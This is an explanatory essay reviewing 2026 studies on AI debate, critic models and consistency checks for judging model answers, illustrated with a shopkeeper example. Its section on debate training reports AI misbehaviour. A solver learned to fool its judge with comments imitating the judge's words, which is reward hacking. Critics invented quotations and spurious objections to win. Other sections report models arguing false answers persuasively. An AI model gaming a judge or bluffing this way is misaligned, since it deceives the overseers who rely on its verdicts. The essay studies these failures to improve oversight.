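*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that how much more persuasive it is to argue for the truth than for a false answer depends on the judge's confidence. People answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100, and discussed five of the questions with an adviser that argued for an assigned answer. Among people whose confidence was 50, models that disagreed with them were only about 1 percentage point more persuasive when arguing for the truth. Among people whose confidence was 90, the difference was about 17 points.

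Nearly all of this difference came from people who had been right at the start. False arguments persuaded an estimated 82% of them at a confidence of 50 and 60% at a confidence of 90. Confidence made less difference to people who had been wrong, so it seems to protect people mainly when they have good reasons for it. The shopkeeper is confident, but she may know little about what makes trade fall, so her confidence may not protect her much.

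Experience with a model helped people judge its arguments only if they learned the right answers. In one experiment, an assistant that had argued for the wrong answer on four questions persuaded 89% of people on the fifth, and one that had argued for the right answer on all four persuaded 90%. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, those rates were 61% and 95%. Someone who asks a model why trade fell will rarely get such feedback.

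Whether a model kept arguing was sometimes more informative than its arguments. Models assigned a false answer abandoned it in 8.0% of conversations, while models assigned a true one did so in only one conversation out of 1,467. Giving up therefore had a likelihood ratio of over 100 in favour of the opposite answer, though the exact figure depends on that single case. Giving up in this way closely resembles trying to argue against a claim and admitting failure. Continuing to argue had a ratio of only about 1.1 in favour of the assigned answer.

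Almost half of these admissions came from one puzzle about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day, where a few steps of arithmetic expose the false answer. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, but Jones and colleagues had already removed the two questions that produced the most concessions. A model that follows instructions more faithfully may make fewer honest concessions that users can learn from.

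### What an opponent adds

In a debate, an opponent can point out what an advocate has omitted. The theorem about ideal debaters assumes a judge that applies a fixed procedure without error, so it doesn't show how real judges will perform. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and nobody opposes it.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) traces the earlier results to what the judge could see. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy on questions about a text that only the debaters could read. In 2024, Khan and colleagues reported gains in the same kind of test with language models as debaters, but the advantage shrank when the judge could read the text. Later that year, Kenton and colleagues tested tasks without hidden information, including mathematics, coding and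 logic. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller there, and debate didn't consistently beat a judge that answered the question directly.

Much of the early benefit therefore seems to have come from debaters supplying evidence the judge lacked. In some of these comparisons, researchers also made consultants defend answers they would not have chosen, which made consultancy look worse.

Elasky and colleagues removed both complications. In their procedure, a model proposes an answer and argues for it, and a critic, played by the same model, decides whether to agree. A weaker model, which sees the whole problem, then judges whether the answer is right. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles about coloured grids. They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong answers, so a judge can't score well by approving everything.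 The table shows the gain over consultancy in points and, for a sample of the judge's correct verdicts, how often the judge worked through the problem itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checks, consultancy | Judge checks, debate | Judge checks, opening critique only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% | 100% |
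| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% | 25% |

Debate clearly helped the first three pairs, although a simpler prompt cut the first pair's gain from 14.0 to 7.3 points. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge alone at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often stopped checking and summarised the critic instead. A user who asks for objections and then treats them as a verdict makes the same mistake as these judges.

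The judges that benefited approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers and rejected right ones about as often as before. This may be because the critics were free to agree. Unlike critics that have to object, they seldom invented objections, and their mistakes were mostly endorsements of wrong answers. An objection from a critic that errs this way is strong evidence, while its agreement is weaker evidence.

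Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. For the three pairs that gained, judges who read only the openings reached the same verdict as judges who read the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. Five pairs are too few for a general rule, and the two that gained nothing also used less capable models. But the result suggests that a user loses little by reading and checking one good critique instead of a full debate, at least when the question allows checking.

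### People and models as judges

Debate made human judges more accurate in a larger set of experiments, reported by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The 507 participants answered questions about little-known science and technology, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). About half held a false general belief about their topic. In one of five groups, people chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy group, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

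Part of the rise from 41.3% to 57.6% may not reflect any ability to recognise the true statement. If debates lead people to choose sides at random, a group that starts at 41.3% will move towards 50%. The group also had only about 90 people, too few to show that 57.6% is better than guessing. Another group gives clearer evidence because it started near 50%. Its accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after reading debates, though the gain wasn't statistically significant once Carro and colleagues corrected for the number of tests they ran. If a judge with 63% accuracy is equally reliable whichever statement is true, their verdict has a likelihood ratio of about 1.7.

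People in these two groups were right 61% of the time overall, but 74% of the time when they rated their confidence in their verdict at 75 or more out of 100 after the debate. A debater's confidence is much less useful, since both sides usually expect to win.

Most of the model judges didn't benefit from debate. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Accuracy for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger models probably had many of the facts already, so a debate could add little and could still lead them to abandon a right answer.

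Letting judges discuss a debate could make them worse at judging it. Carro and colleagues told some model judges to hold true general beliefs and others to hold false ones, then had them confer in panels. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority abandoned right answers 25.8% of the time and wrong answers 17.7% of the time. But in panels of seven drawn from different models, minority judges abandoned right answers 11.1% of the time and wrong answers 27.8% of the time.

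The judges may have followed an instruction to believe something false more stubbornly than one to believe something true, so the result for identical models doesn't show that falsehood is more persuasive in general. It still suggests that a user shouldn't ask several copies of one model to decide by discussion whether an objection is sound. Making those panels reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

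### Devices that work for either side

Rhetoric can also sway people who hear both sides. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) generated debates about four detective stories with known solutions. One model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Both were given the same facts and told not to invent any. The researchers then had a model rewrite one side's arguments using one of four devices: anchoring the reader on information presented early, extra length, logical fallacies, or professional-sounding jargon. Each of 369 people read one debate and named the guilty party.

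The devices moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Moving the devices from the side accusing the innocent suspect to the side accusing the culprit would therefore raise the share of people who got the answer right by about 17 points, with the facts of the case unchanged. The estimates for single devices ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant.

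Ordinary rhetoric may have less effect than it did in this study, because Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it swayed at least one of six AI judges towards the side with the rhetorical device and none the other way. The longer versions also contained an extra supporting reason, and giving weight to a reason isn't necessarily a mistake.

People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the actual culprit spoke first and 41% when that side spoke second. Speaking order may not explain the gap, because each story kept the same order throughout. The side accusing the culprit spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, and the second pair may have been harder.

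Noticing a device might protect a judge from it. The 88 people who correctly identified which side had used one chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But they identified the side after giving their verdict, and people who have already rejected a side may be quicker to call it biased. People who mentioned physical evidence when explaining their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other explanations. This too is only a correlation, though it fits the finding that model judges do better when they check claims.

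### Training a critic to win

Nobody trained the debaters in these experiments to exploit their judges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did train models against a judge. They used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model replaces human raters. A Gemini 2.5 Flash model solved competition mathematics problems, and a weaker Gemini model judged whether each final answer was right. The judge stayed fixed during training and never saw the correct answers.

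Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that looked like the judge's own words. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained these comments. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less closely related to the truth.

Kenton and colleagues then trained the same model to play both solver and critic. The solver's reward was the fraction of the judge's votes that favoured it, and the critic's reward was the remaining fraction. The judge's accuracy held roughly steady for much longer with a critic than without one, and the solver's accuracy didn't collapse. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a solver trained on the correct answers. Avoiding the later decline matters more than the small improvement at the peak, because developers who lack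 correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

This success depended on limiting the critic to between 50 and 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. Its apparent detection and false-alarm rates must both have been close to 100%, so an accepted objection was almost no evidence that the solution was wrong. However, a short critique may leave out the detail needed to explain a subtle error.

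The standard instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often conceded that a solution had no flaw. By the end of training it rarely did, because conceding earned no reward. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning but also quibbled over wording. A critic with these incentives almost always objects, so its user has to rely entirely on the judge.

When the judge was weaker and could write only a short verdict without reasoning first, the critic began to bluff, inventing quotations from the solution and claiming that the solver had misread the question. The judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply made the judge more accurate and refocused it on the mathematics, whereas replies had added almost nothing in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues. A reply is probably most useful when the critic may be bluffing and the judge can't check the critic's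 claims alone.

Kenton and colleagues also trained the critic using the correct answers. It learned well when they rewarded it for classifying solutions as right or wrong, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. So finding a flaw and getting a judge to accept it are partly separate abilities, and a model can satisfy premise 2 while premise 5 still fails.

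Similar experiments by Wells and colleagues (2026), which Kenton and colleagues describe, went less well. Solvers became more accurate, but critics learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the problems were too easy for the models, which led Wells and colleagues to restrict how long the models could reason. Wells and colleagues themselves think a critic will exploit its judge by default unless the rules prevent it.

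### When the truth has the advantage

The argument that truth has an advantage rests on the claim by Irving and colleagues that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A false account has to conflict with some fact, and an opponent can look for the conflict. In the clearest example, the sourdough puzzle, the models couldn't keep defending an answer that simple arithmetic contradicted. Confident people who were right resisted false arguments better than unsure people did, and good critics helped judges reject wrong programs without making them reject more correct ones.

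The case against judges being able to tell the difference is that they respond to how an argument looks. A false argument can look as good as a true one, and its author can invent whatever evidence would be most convincing. GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories about as well as it rebutted them, and the devices used in the detective debates worked for either side. An opponent can't always correct this, because the judge has to recognise that the rebuttal is sound, and the honest side may be unable to point to a specific error in an obfuscated argument.

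These results conflict less than they seem to. The true side had the largest advantage where something limited the false side's ability to mislead. In the programming and puzzle tasks, the judge could test an objection. For people who were confident and right, the limit was probably what they already knew. Instructing GPT-4o to be accurate made it much less effective at promoting a conspiracy theory than at rebutting one. The true side had little or no advantage on average where people were unsure, could not check what they were told, and heard from a model that was free to invent evidence. The gains among Carro and colleagues' human judges may be an exception, since those judges could rely only on the debate, but the evidence for those gains is weak.

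The shopkeeper's situation is closer to the unfavourable conditions. She likes her explanation about the parking charges, knows little about retail economics and has no correct answer to check it against. If nothing in the model's reply convinces her, that may be more because her explanation appeals to her than because it is right. But she can test the objection about the next town without judging how well the model argued, by asking a trader there whether takings fell, and when.

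## Consistency checks in place of counterarguments

In a consistency check, the user asks the model several related questions, rather than asking for an objection, and looks for answers that can't all be right. Suppose the shopkeeper asks how likely takings on her street are to rise by at least 5% next year, and the model answers 30%. In a new conversation, she asks about a rise of at least 10%, and it answers 40%. Any rise of at least 10% is also a rise of at least 5%, so at least one of these probabilities is wrong. She can see this without judging an argument or knowing anything about retail economics.

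### Four kinds of check

The simplest check is to ask the model the same question in several new conversations. A model picks its words partly at random, so its answers often differ when no one answer is much more likely than the others. Self-consistency, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes the most common answer, and that answer's share of the replies can serve as a confidence score. If seven of ten replies give parking charges as the main cause of the fall in trade, the score for that answer is 70%.

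Counting is harder when replies express the same answer in different words. Semantic entropy, a measure from Kuhn and colleagues (2023) and Farquhar and colleagues (2024), deals with this by grouping answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a language model can judge, as *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) explains. If a share p_k of the answers falls into group k, and there are M groups, then, in the version that *HalluScan* (2026) uses, the semantic entropy is

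H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p_M log p_M).

Suppose a model is asked five times for the capital of Australia and answers: "Canberra", "It's Canberra", "The capital is Canberra", "Sydney" and "Melbourne". Grouped by meaning, the answers have shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so with natural logarithms H = 0.31 + 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.95. Treating the five wordings as different answers would give 1.61, the highest possible value, and greatly overstate the model's uncertainty. H would be 0 if all five answers had the same meaning, whether that was Canberra or the wrong answer, Sydney.

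*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) points out that a small sample can miss an answer the model would sometimes give, and that strict groups ignore partial similarity between answers. The measure also detects only false answers that are arbitrary, which tend to change from one attempt to the next. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) calls these confabulations.

A third check compares a claim with its negation. If the model gives 80% to "parking charges reduced trade" and 45% to "parking charges did not reduce trade", the total is 125% when it should be 100%. The same pair can expose sycophancy in a model's objections, but this check uses only the probabilities. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) found that the totals for Qwen3.8-27B differed from 100% by 12.2 percentage points when the model stated its probabilities and by 29.3 points when they came from the scores of its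 first word. For Jev, a model built to return decisions with probabilities, the difference was only 6.4 points. But Jev's probabilities for three options, exactly one of which had to be true, added up to about 114%.

Forecasts can also have more complicated links. Suppose the model gives a 40% chance that the council will scrap the charges, and a 70% chance that trade will recover if the council scraps them. The chance that both will happen must then be 0.4 × 0.7 = 28%. If the model separately gives a 45% chance that both will happen, its forecasts conflict.

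### What a conflict proves

When answers contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which. The shopkeeper's claim may still be true, because the error could be in the answer to the related question. Even if the answers are consistent, they could all be wrong.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) used this asymmetry to test systems whose answers nobody can grade. One was Leela Chess Zero, which plays chess far better than people do. No human can say exactly how good a position is, but some pairs of positions must be equally good. For example, when a player has only one legal move, making it can't change who should win. Leela's evaluations run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and they changed by more than 0.1 after a forced move in 0.4% of 400,000 positions. In positions without pawns, rotating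 or reflecting the board also makes no difference to the game, but it changed Leela's evaluation by more than 0.1 in 6.1% of 200,000 positions.

Fluri and colleagues then used an algorithm that repeatedly altered positions to make Leela more inconsistent. For some sizes of error, it found up to nine times as many failures as random testing. Passing a few randomly chosen checks is therefore weaker evidence than passing a determined search. They also warn that even a search that finds nothing doesn't show there are no errors.

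In tests of GPT-4's forecasts, its probabilities for an event and its negation added up to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2 in 10.9% of cases, and it strongly violated Bayes' rule in 58.8%. Telling the model to work out the opposite question first reduced the negation failures to 2.9%. But its answers to reworded questions became slightly less consistent, and it did no better on Bayes' rule. A model can evidently pass one check more often without becoming more consistent overall.

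### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

If inconsistency predicted inaccuracy, users could assess forecasts years before the events happen. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested for this link in eight models, with and without step-by-step reasoning. They measured inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against a model's probabilities. For instance, if a model gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning, a trader can bet against both and profit whoever wins.

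They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The table shows how strongly inconsistency on various checks correlated with a worse Brier score. The last row shows the same correlation for the models' error rate on MMLU, a general knowledge exam.

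| Measure | Questions from prediction sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Same probability for a reworded question | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| MMLU error rate | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The conditional check predicted accuracy well, but on the news questions, forecasters that were more consistent on the negation check tended to be less accurate. All ten checks combined predicted accuracy only slightly better than the exam did, though a second way of measuring inconsistency raised their correlations to 0.85 and 0.66. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few forecasters and that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. So the results don't show that a given model's consistent forecasts are more accurate than its inconsistent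 ones.

The negation check may predict poorly because it is easy to pass. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster answering 50% to every question passes it, the rewording check and one other check. By our calculation, that forecaster satisfies seven of their ten rules. It fails the conditional check because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

Forcing forecasts to agree also doesn't guarantee accuracy. The shopkeeper could turn 80% and 45% into 64% and 36% by dividing both by 1.25, but this uses no new information about parking. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to remove the trader's profit, the forecasts became more consistent on the checks used in the adjustment, but not reliably more accurate.

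Yuan, Alur and colleagues had more success in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) by using the reasoning behind the forecasts. They generated related questions for each original question and had GPT-5.1, with access to a search engine, forecast them all. They then trained a smaller model to read the forecasts and reasoning and produce revised probabilities. On questions that appeared after the smaller model's release, the revised probabilities were 82% to 90% less inconsistent and improved the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138.

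Moving the original forecasts to the nearest consistent set removed every conflict but improved the score by only 2.8%. Asking an untrained model to reconcile the forecasts also removed every conflict but made the score 4.0% worse. When Yuan and colleagues left out the forecaster's reasoning, the gain from their method fell to 2.7%. Most of the benefit seems to come from comparing the evidence behind conflicting forecasts.

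It probably also matters whether the model is given the related questions together. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most models gave largely consistent probabilities for the possible outcomes of an event. A model given all the outcomes at once can use arithmetic to make its probabilities add up, so the shopkeeper should ask each question in a separate conversation.

### DINCO: rating the rival answers

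A model may give a claim high confidence mainly because the claim is in front of it. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, call this suggestibility. A model that knows nothing about an actor might give 60% to his having been born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% to 1990. Their method, DINCO (distractor-normalized coherence), uses such conflicts to reduce the model's confidence:

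1. The model answers a question.
2. It writes several rival answers.
3. It rates its confidence in each answer separately, without seeing the others.
4. Another model compares their meanings, so that rivals count for less if they repeat one another or don't contradict the original answer.
5. The method adds up the original confidence and the weighted confidence in the rivals. If the total is more than 1, it divides the original confidence by the total.
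6. It averages the result with the answer's self-consistency score, the share of repeated attempts that gave the same answer.

Suppose the shopkeeper's model gives 0.8 to parking charges as the main cause, 0.7 to a new retail park and 0.5 to falling wages. These add up to 2.0, and dividing by that total lowers its confidence in parking charges to 0.4. If four of five fresh replies also name parking charges, the final score is (0.4 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.6. If the model had given the other two causes only 0.1 each, the total would have been 1.0 and its confidence in parking charges would have stayed at 0.8.

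Wang and Stengel-Eskin compared DINCO with plain confidence, which here means the model's self-verification score for its answer. Lower calibration error and higher AUROC are better.

| Model and questions | Calibration error: plain | Calibration error: self-consistency | Calibration error: DINCO | AUROC: plain | AUROC: self-consistency | AUROC: DINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, hard facts | 0.547 | 0.220 | 0.089 | 0.644 | 0.750 | 0.786 |
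| Gemini 2.5 Flash, hard facts | 0.409 | 0.170 | 0.088 | 0.617 | 0.748 | 0.762 |
| Qwen3-8B, trivia | 0.240 | 0.236 | 0.097 | 0.817 | 0.785 | 0.879 |

DINCO used five rivals and five repeated answers. For Qwen3-8B, this took 32% more computation than self-consistency with ten answers, but self-consistency was less well calibrated than DINCO even with 100 answers.

The gains were smaller without access to the model's word probabilities, which chatbot users usually can't see. DINCO still made GPT-4.1 less overconfident, with a calibration error of 0.161 compared with 0.547 for the plain method. But it didn't make the scores better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.605, lower than the 0.644 that plain confidence achieved with access to word probabilities.

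Showing a model all the rival answers at once can produce larger gains, but they are harder to interpret. In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) gave models the correct answer alongside three wrong ones. GPT-4o's calibration error on hard factual questions fell from 0.450 to 0.037, but its accuracy also rose from 35% to 73%, since it only had to recognise the right answer. Outside such a test, someone listing possible answers can't be sure the correct one is among them.

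### Errors that the model repeats

DINCO relies on the model giving high confidence to a false answer's rivals as well as to the answer itself. If the model gives a misconception high confidence and rates every rival near zero, DINCO's confidence estimate stays high. Repeated sampling has the same weakness.

*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) proves that agreement can be high and wrong only if a single wrong answer is common. If a model's wrong replies were always split evenly between two or more answers, no wrong answer could make up more than half of all replies in the long run, so agreement above 50% would guarantee a right answer. In practice, wrong replies are more concentrated. When the models' most common answer was wrong, the agreement needed for such a guarantee was typically 67% to 75%, and in half of these cases it was higher.

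In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied the extreme case, which they call self-consistent errors, where a model gives the same wrong answer in its most likely reply and in 15 randomly sampled ones. Larger models in the Qwen and Llama families made far fewer other errors than smaller ones, but as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 at separating right answers from errors that varied. For self-consistent errors, the AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54, about as good as guessing. The drop follows partly from the definition of entropy, since an answer that never varies has an entropy of zero. But self-verification also did worse on self-consistent errors, with its AUROC falling from 0.67–0.85 to 0.53–0.75, so models are evidently worse at recognising the errors they repeat.

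Newer models make such errors too. In September 2026, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 trivia questions, later dropping one because its answer was disputed (*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, 2026). They then asked each model every question three more times. DeepSeek repeated its original mistake all three times for four of its nine errors, and Sonnet did so for two of its eight. Even if the models had also repeated every right answer all three times, the likelihood ratio for such agreement across both models would be only 17/6, or about 2.8. This figure is very rough because it is based on only 17 errors.

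In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (October 2026), Zhang, Gondara and Novikova tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 800 finance questions. They altered each question in up to ten ways, such as rewording it, reordering the options or adding irrelevant text, and scored the agreement among the answers from 0 to 1.

| Consistency of the answers | Right | Wrong | Share right | Likelihood ratio in favour of the answer |
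|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or higher | 19,579 | 1,213 | 94% | 1.5 |
| Below 0.8 | 1,577 | 801 | 66% | 0.19 |

Consistency was weak evidence that an answer was right. Inconsistency was fairly strong evidence of an error, but two-thirds of the inconsistent answers were still right because most answers were right overall. Highly consistent answers made up 60% of the errors, and stricter thresholds hardly helped. In 78% of these highly consistent errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version of the question.

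Reasoning before answering can make a model's errors more alike. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared two Qwen3 models' answers on five benchmarks with reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the larger model on a set of mathematics problems, the chance rose from 30% to 49%. But reasoning also made errors rarer, and the two effects roughly cancelled out, so taking the most common answer was about as useful as without reasoning.

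Asking different models helps but doesn't remove the problem. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same errors as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen's errors were self-consistent. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families agreed on an answer marked wrong for only six of 198 advanced science questions, and two of those answers were right. The other four came from shared habits, such as giving an energy per mole when the answer key gave it per gram. However, Zhang and colleagues found 159 consistent errors that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 shared, about 3.5 times the number expected if the two models failed independently.

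### Confidence measures that come apart

A user might hope to catch a repeated error by measuring the model's confidence in several ways. In *Not One Belief* (October 2026), Tran took four measures from the same conversations: the confidence the model stated, the probability it gave to the words of its answer, its self-verification score, and the output of a probe, a simple program trained to predict from the model's internal activity whether its first answer was right.

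Tran asked Qwen2.5-7B to answer 200 trivia questions again without giving it any new information. The model's average stated confidence fell by 0.10, while the probability of its words rose by 0.14 and the probe's score rose by 0.15. Its self-verification score hardly changed. When the user argued for a wrong answer, the self-verification score fell by 0.26, but the probe's score fell by only 0.03. The probe's score even rose for answers that stayed wrong, so it seemed to track whether the model kept its answer more than whether the answer was right.

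Only this model showed this exact pattern, but the measures also disagreed in the other models Tran tested. Two high scores therefore shouldn't count as two confirmations unless someone has shown that both measures track accuracy on similar questions.

Tran also followed 81 wrong answers that Qwen had repeated when asked again. Asking three more times corrected two of them, and asking in a fresh conversation corrected none. Telling the model the right answer corrected 75% to 95% of them, depending on the wording.

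### Cost and reach compared with asking for objections

These checks differ in how many requests they need and in which errors they can reveal.

| Method | Requests | Errors it can reveal | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling, semantic entropy | Usually 5 to 15 | Guesses that vary between replies | False beliefs that the model repeats |
| Claim and negation | 2 | Acceptance of whatever the prompt contains | False beliefs that hold under both wordings |
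| Linked forecasts | 2 or more, plus writing the questions | Probabilities that can't all be right | Coherent forecasts that are wrong |
| DINCO | 10 or more | Confidence that extends to rival answers | False beliefs with no plausible rival |
| Asking for objections | 1 or more, plus a judge's time | Flaws that the model can find and explain | Flaws that it can't find or doesn't mention |

Consistency checks have an advantage when a judge is easily swayed, because comparing two probabilities, such as 30% and 40%, leaves no room for rhetoric. They also work on forecasts that nobody can yet refute. But someone has to verify that the questions have the logical link the check assumes, such as one claim being the exact negation of the other.

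Unlike these checks, an objection can supply a reason. If the model's probabilities add up to 125%, the shopkeeper can see that something is wrong with them. If the model objects that trade fell just as far in the next town, she knows what to investigate. An objection can also expose a myth that the model repeats, provided the model has learned the correction.

Consistency checks and requests for counterarguments both fail when the model has learned something false and nothing that contradicts it. It then gives the same answer every time and raises no objection. Suppose consistent answers occur among right and wrong answers at the rates Zhang and colleagues found, and take the earlier critic that objects to 50.4% of false claims and 10% of true ones. If the critic missed consistent and inconsistent errors at the same rate, a consistent answer with no objection would have a likelihood ratio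 of about 2.8. But if it missed 70% of the consistent errors, the ratio would be 2.0, only slightly above the 1.8 from the missing objection alone.

Outside information can help where both approaches fail, if it bears on the error. When Tran gave four models a retrieved sentence that contained the right answer, they corrected 67% to 76% of their repeated errors. When he gave them the most relevant sentence that didn't contain the answer, they corrected at most 12%. If the shopkeeper's model has never seen the next town's takings, giving it those figures is likely to help more than asking it the same question ten more times.
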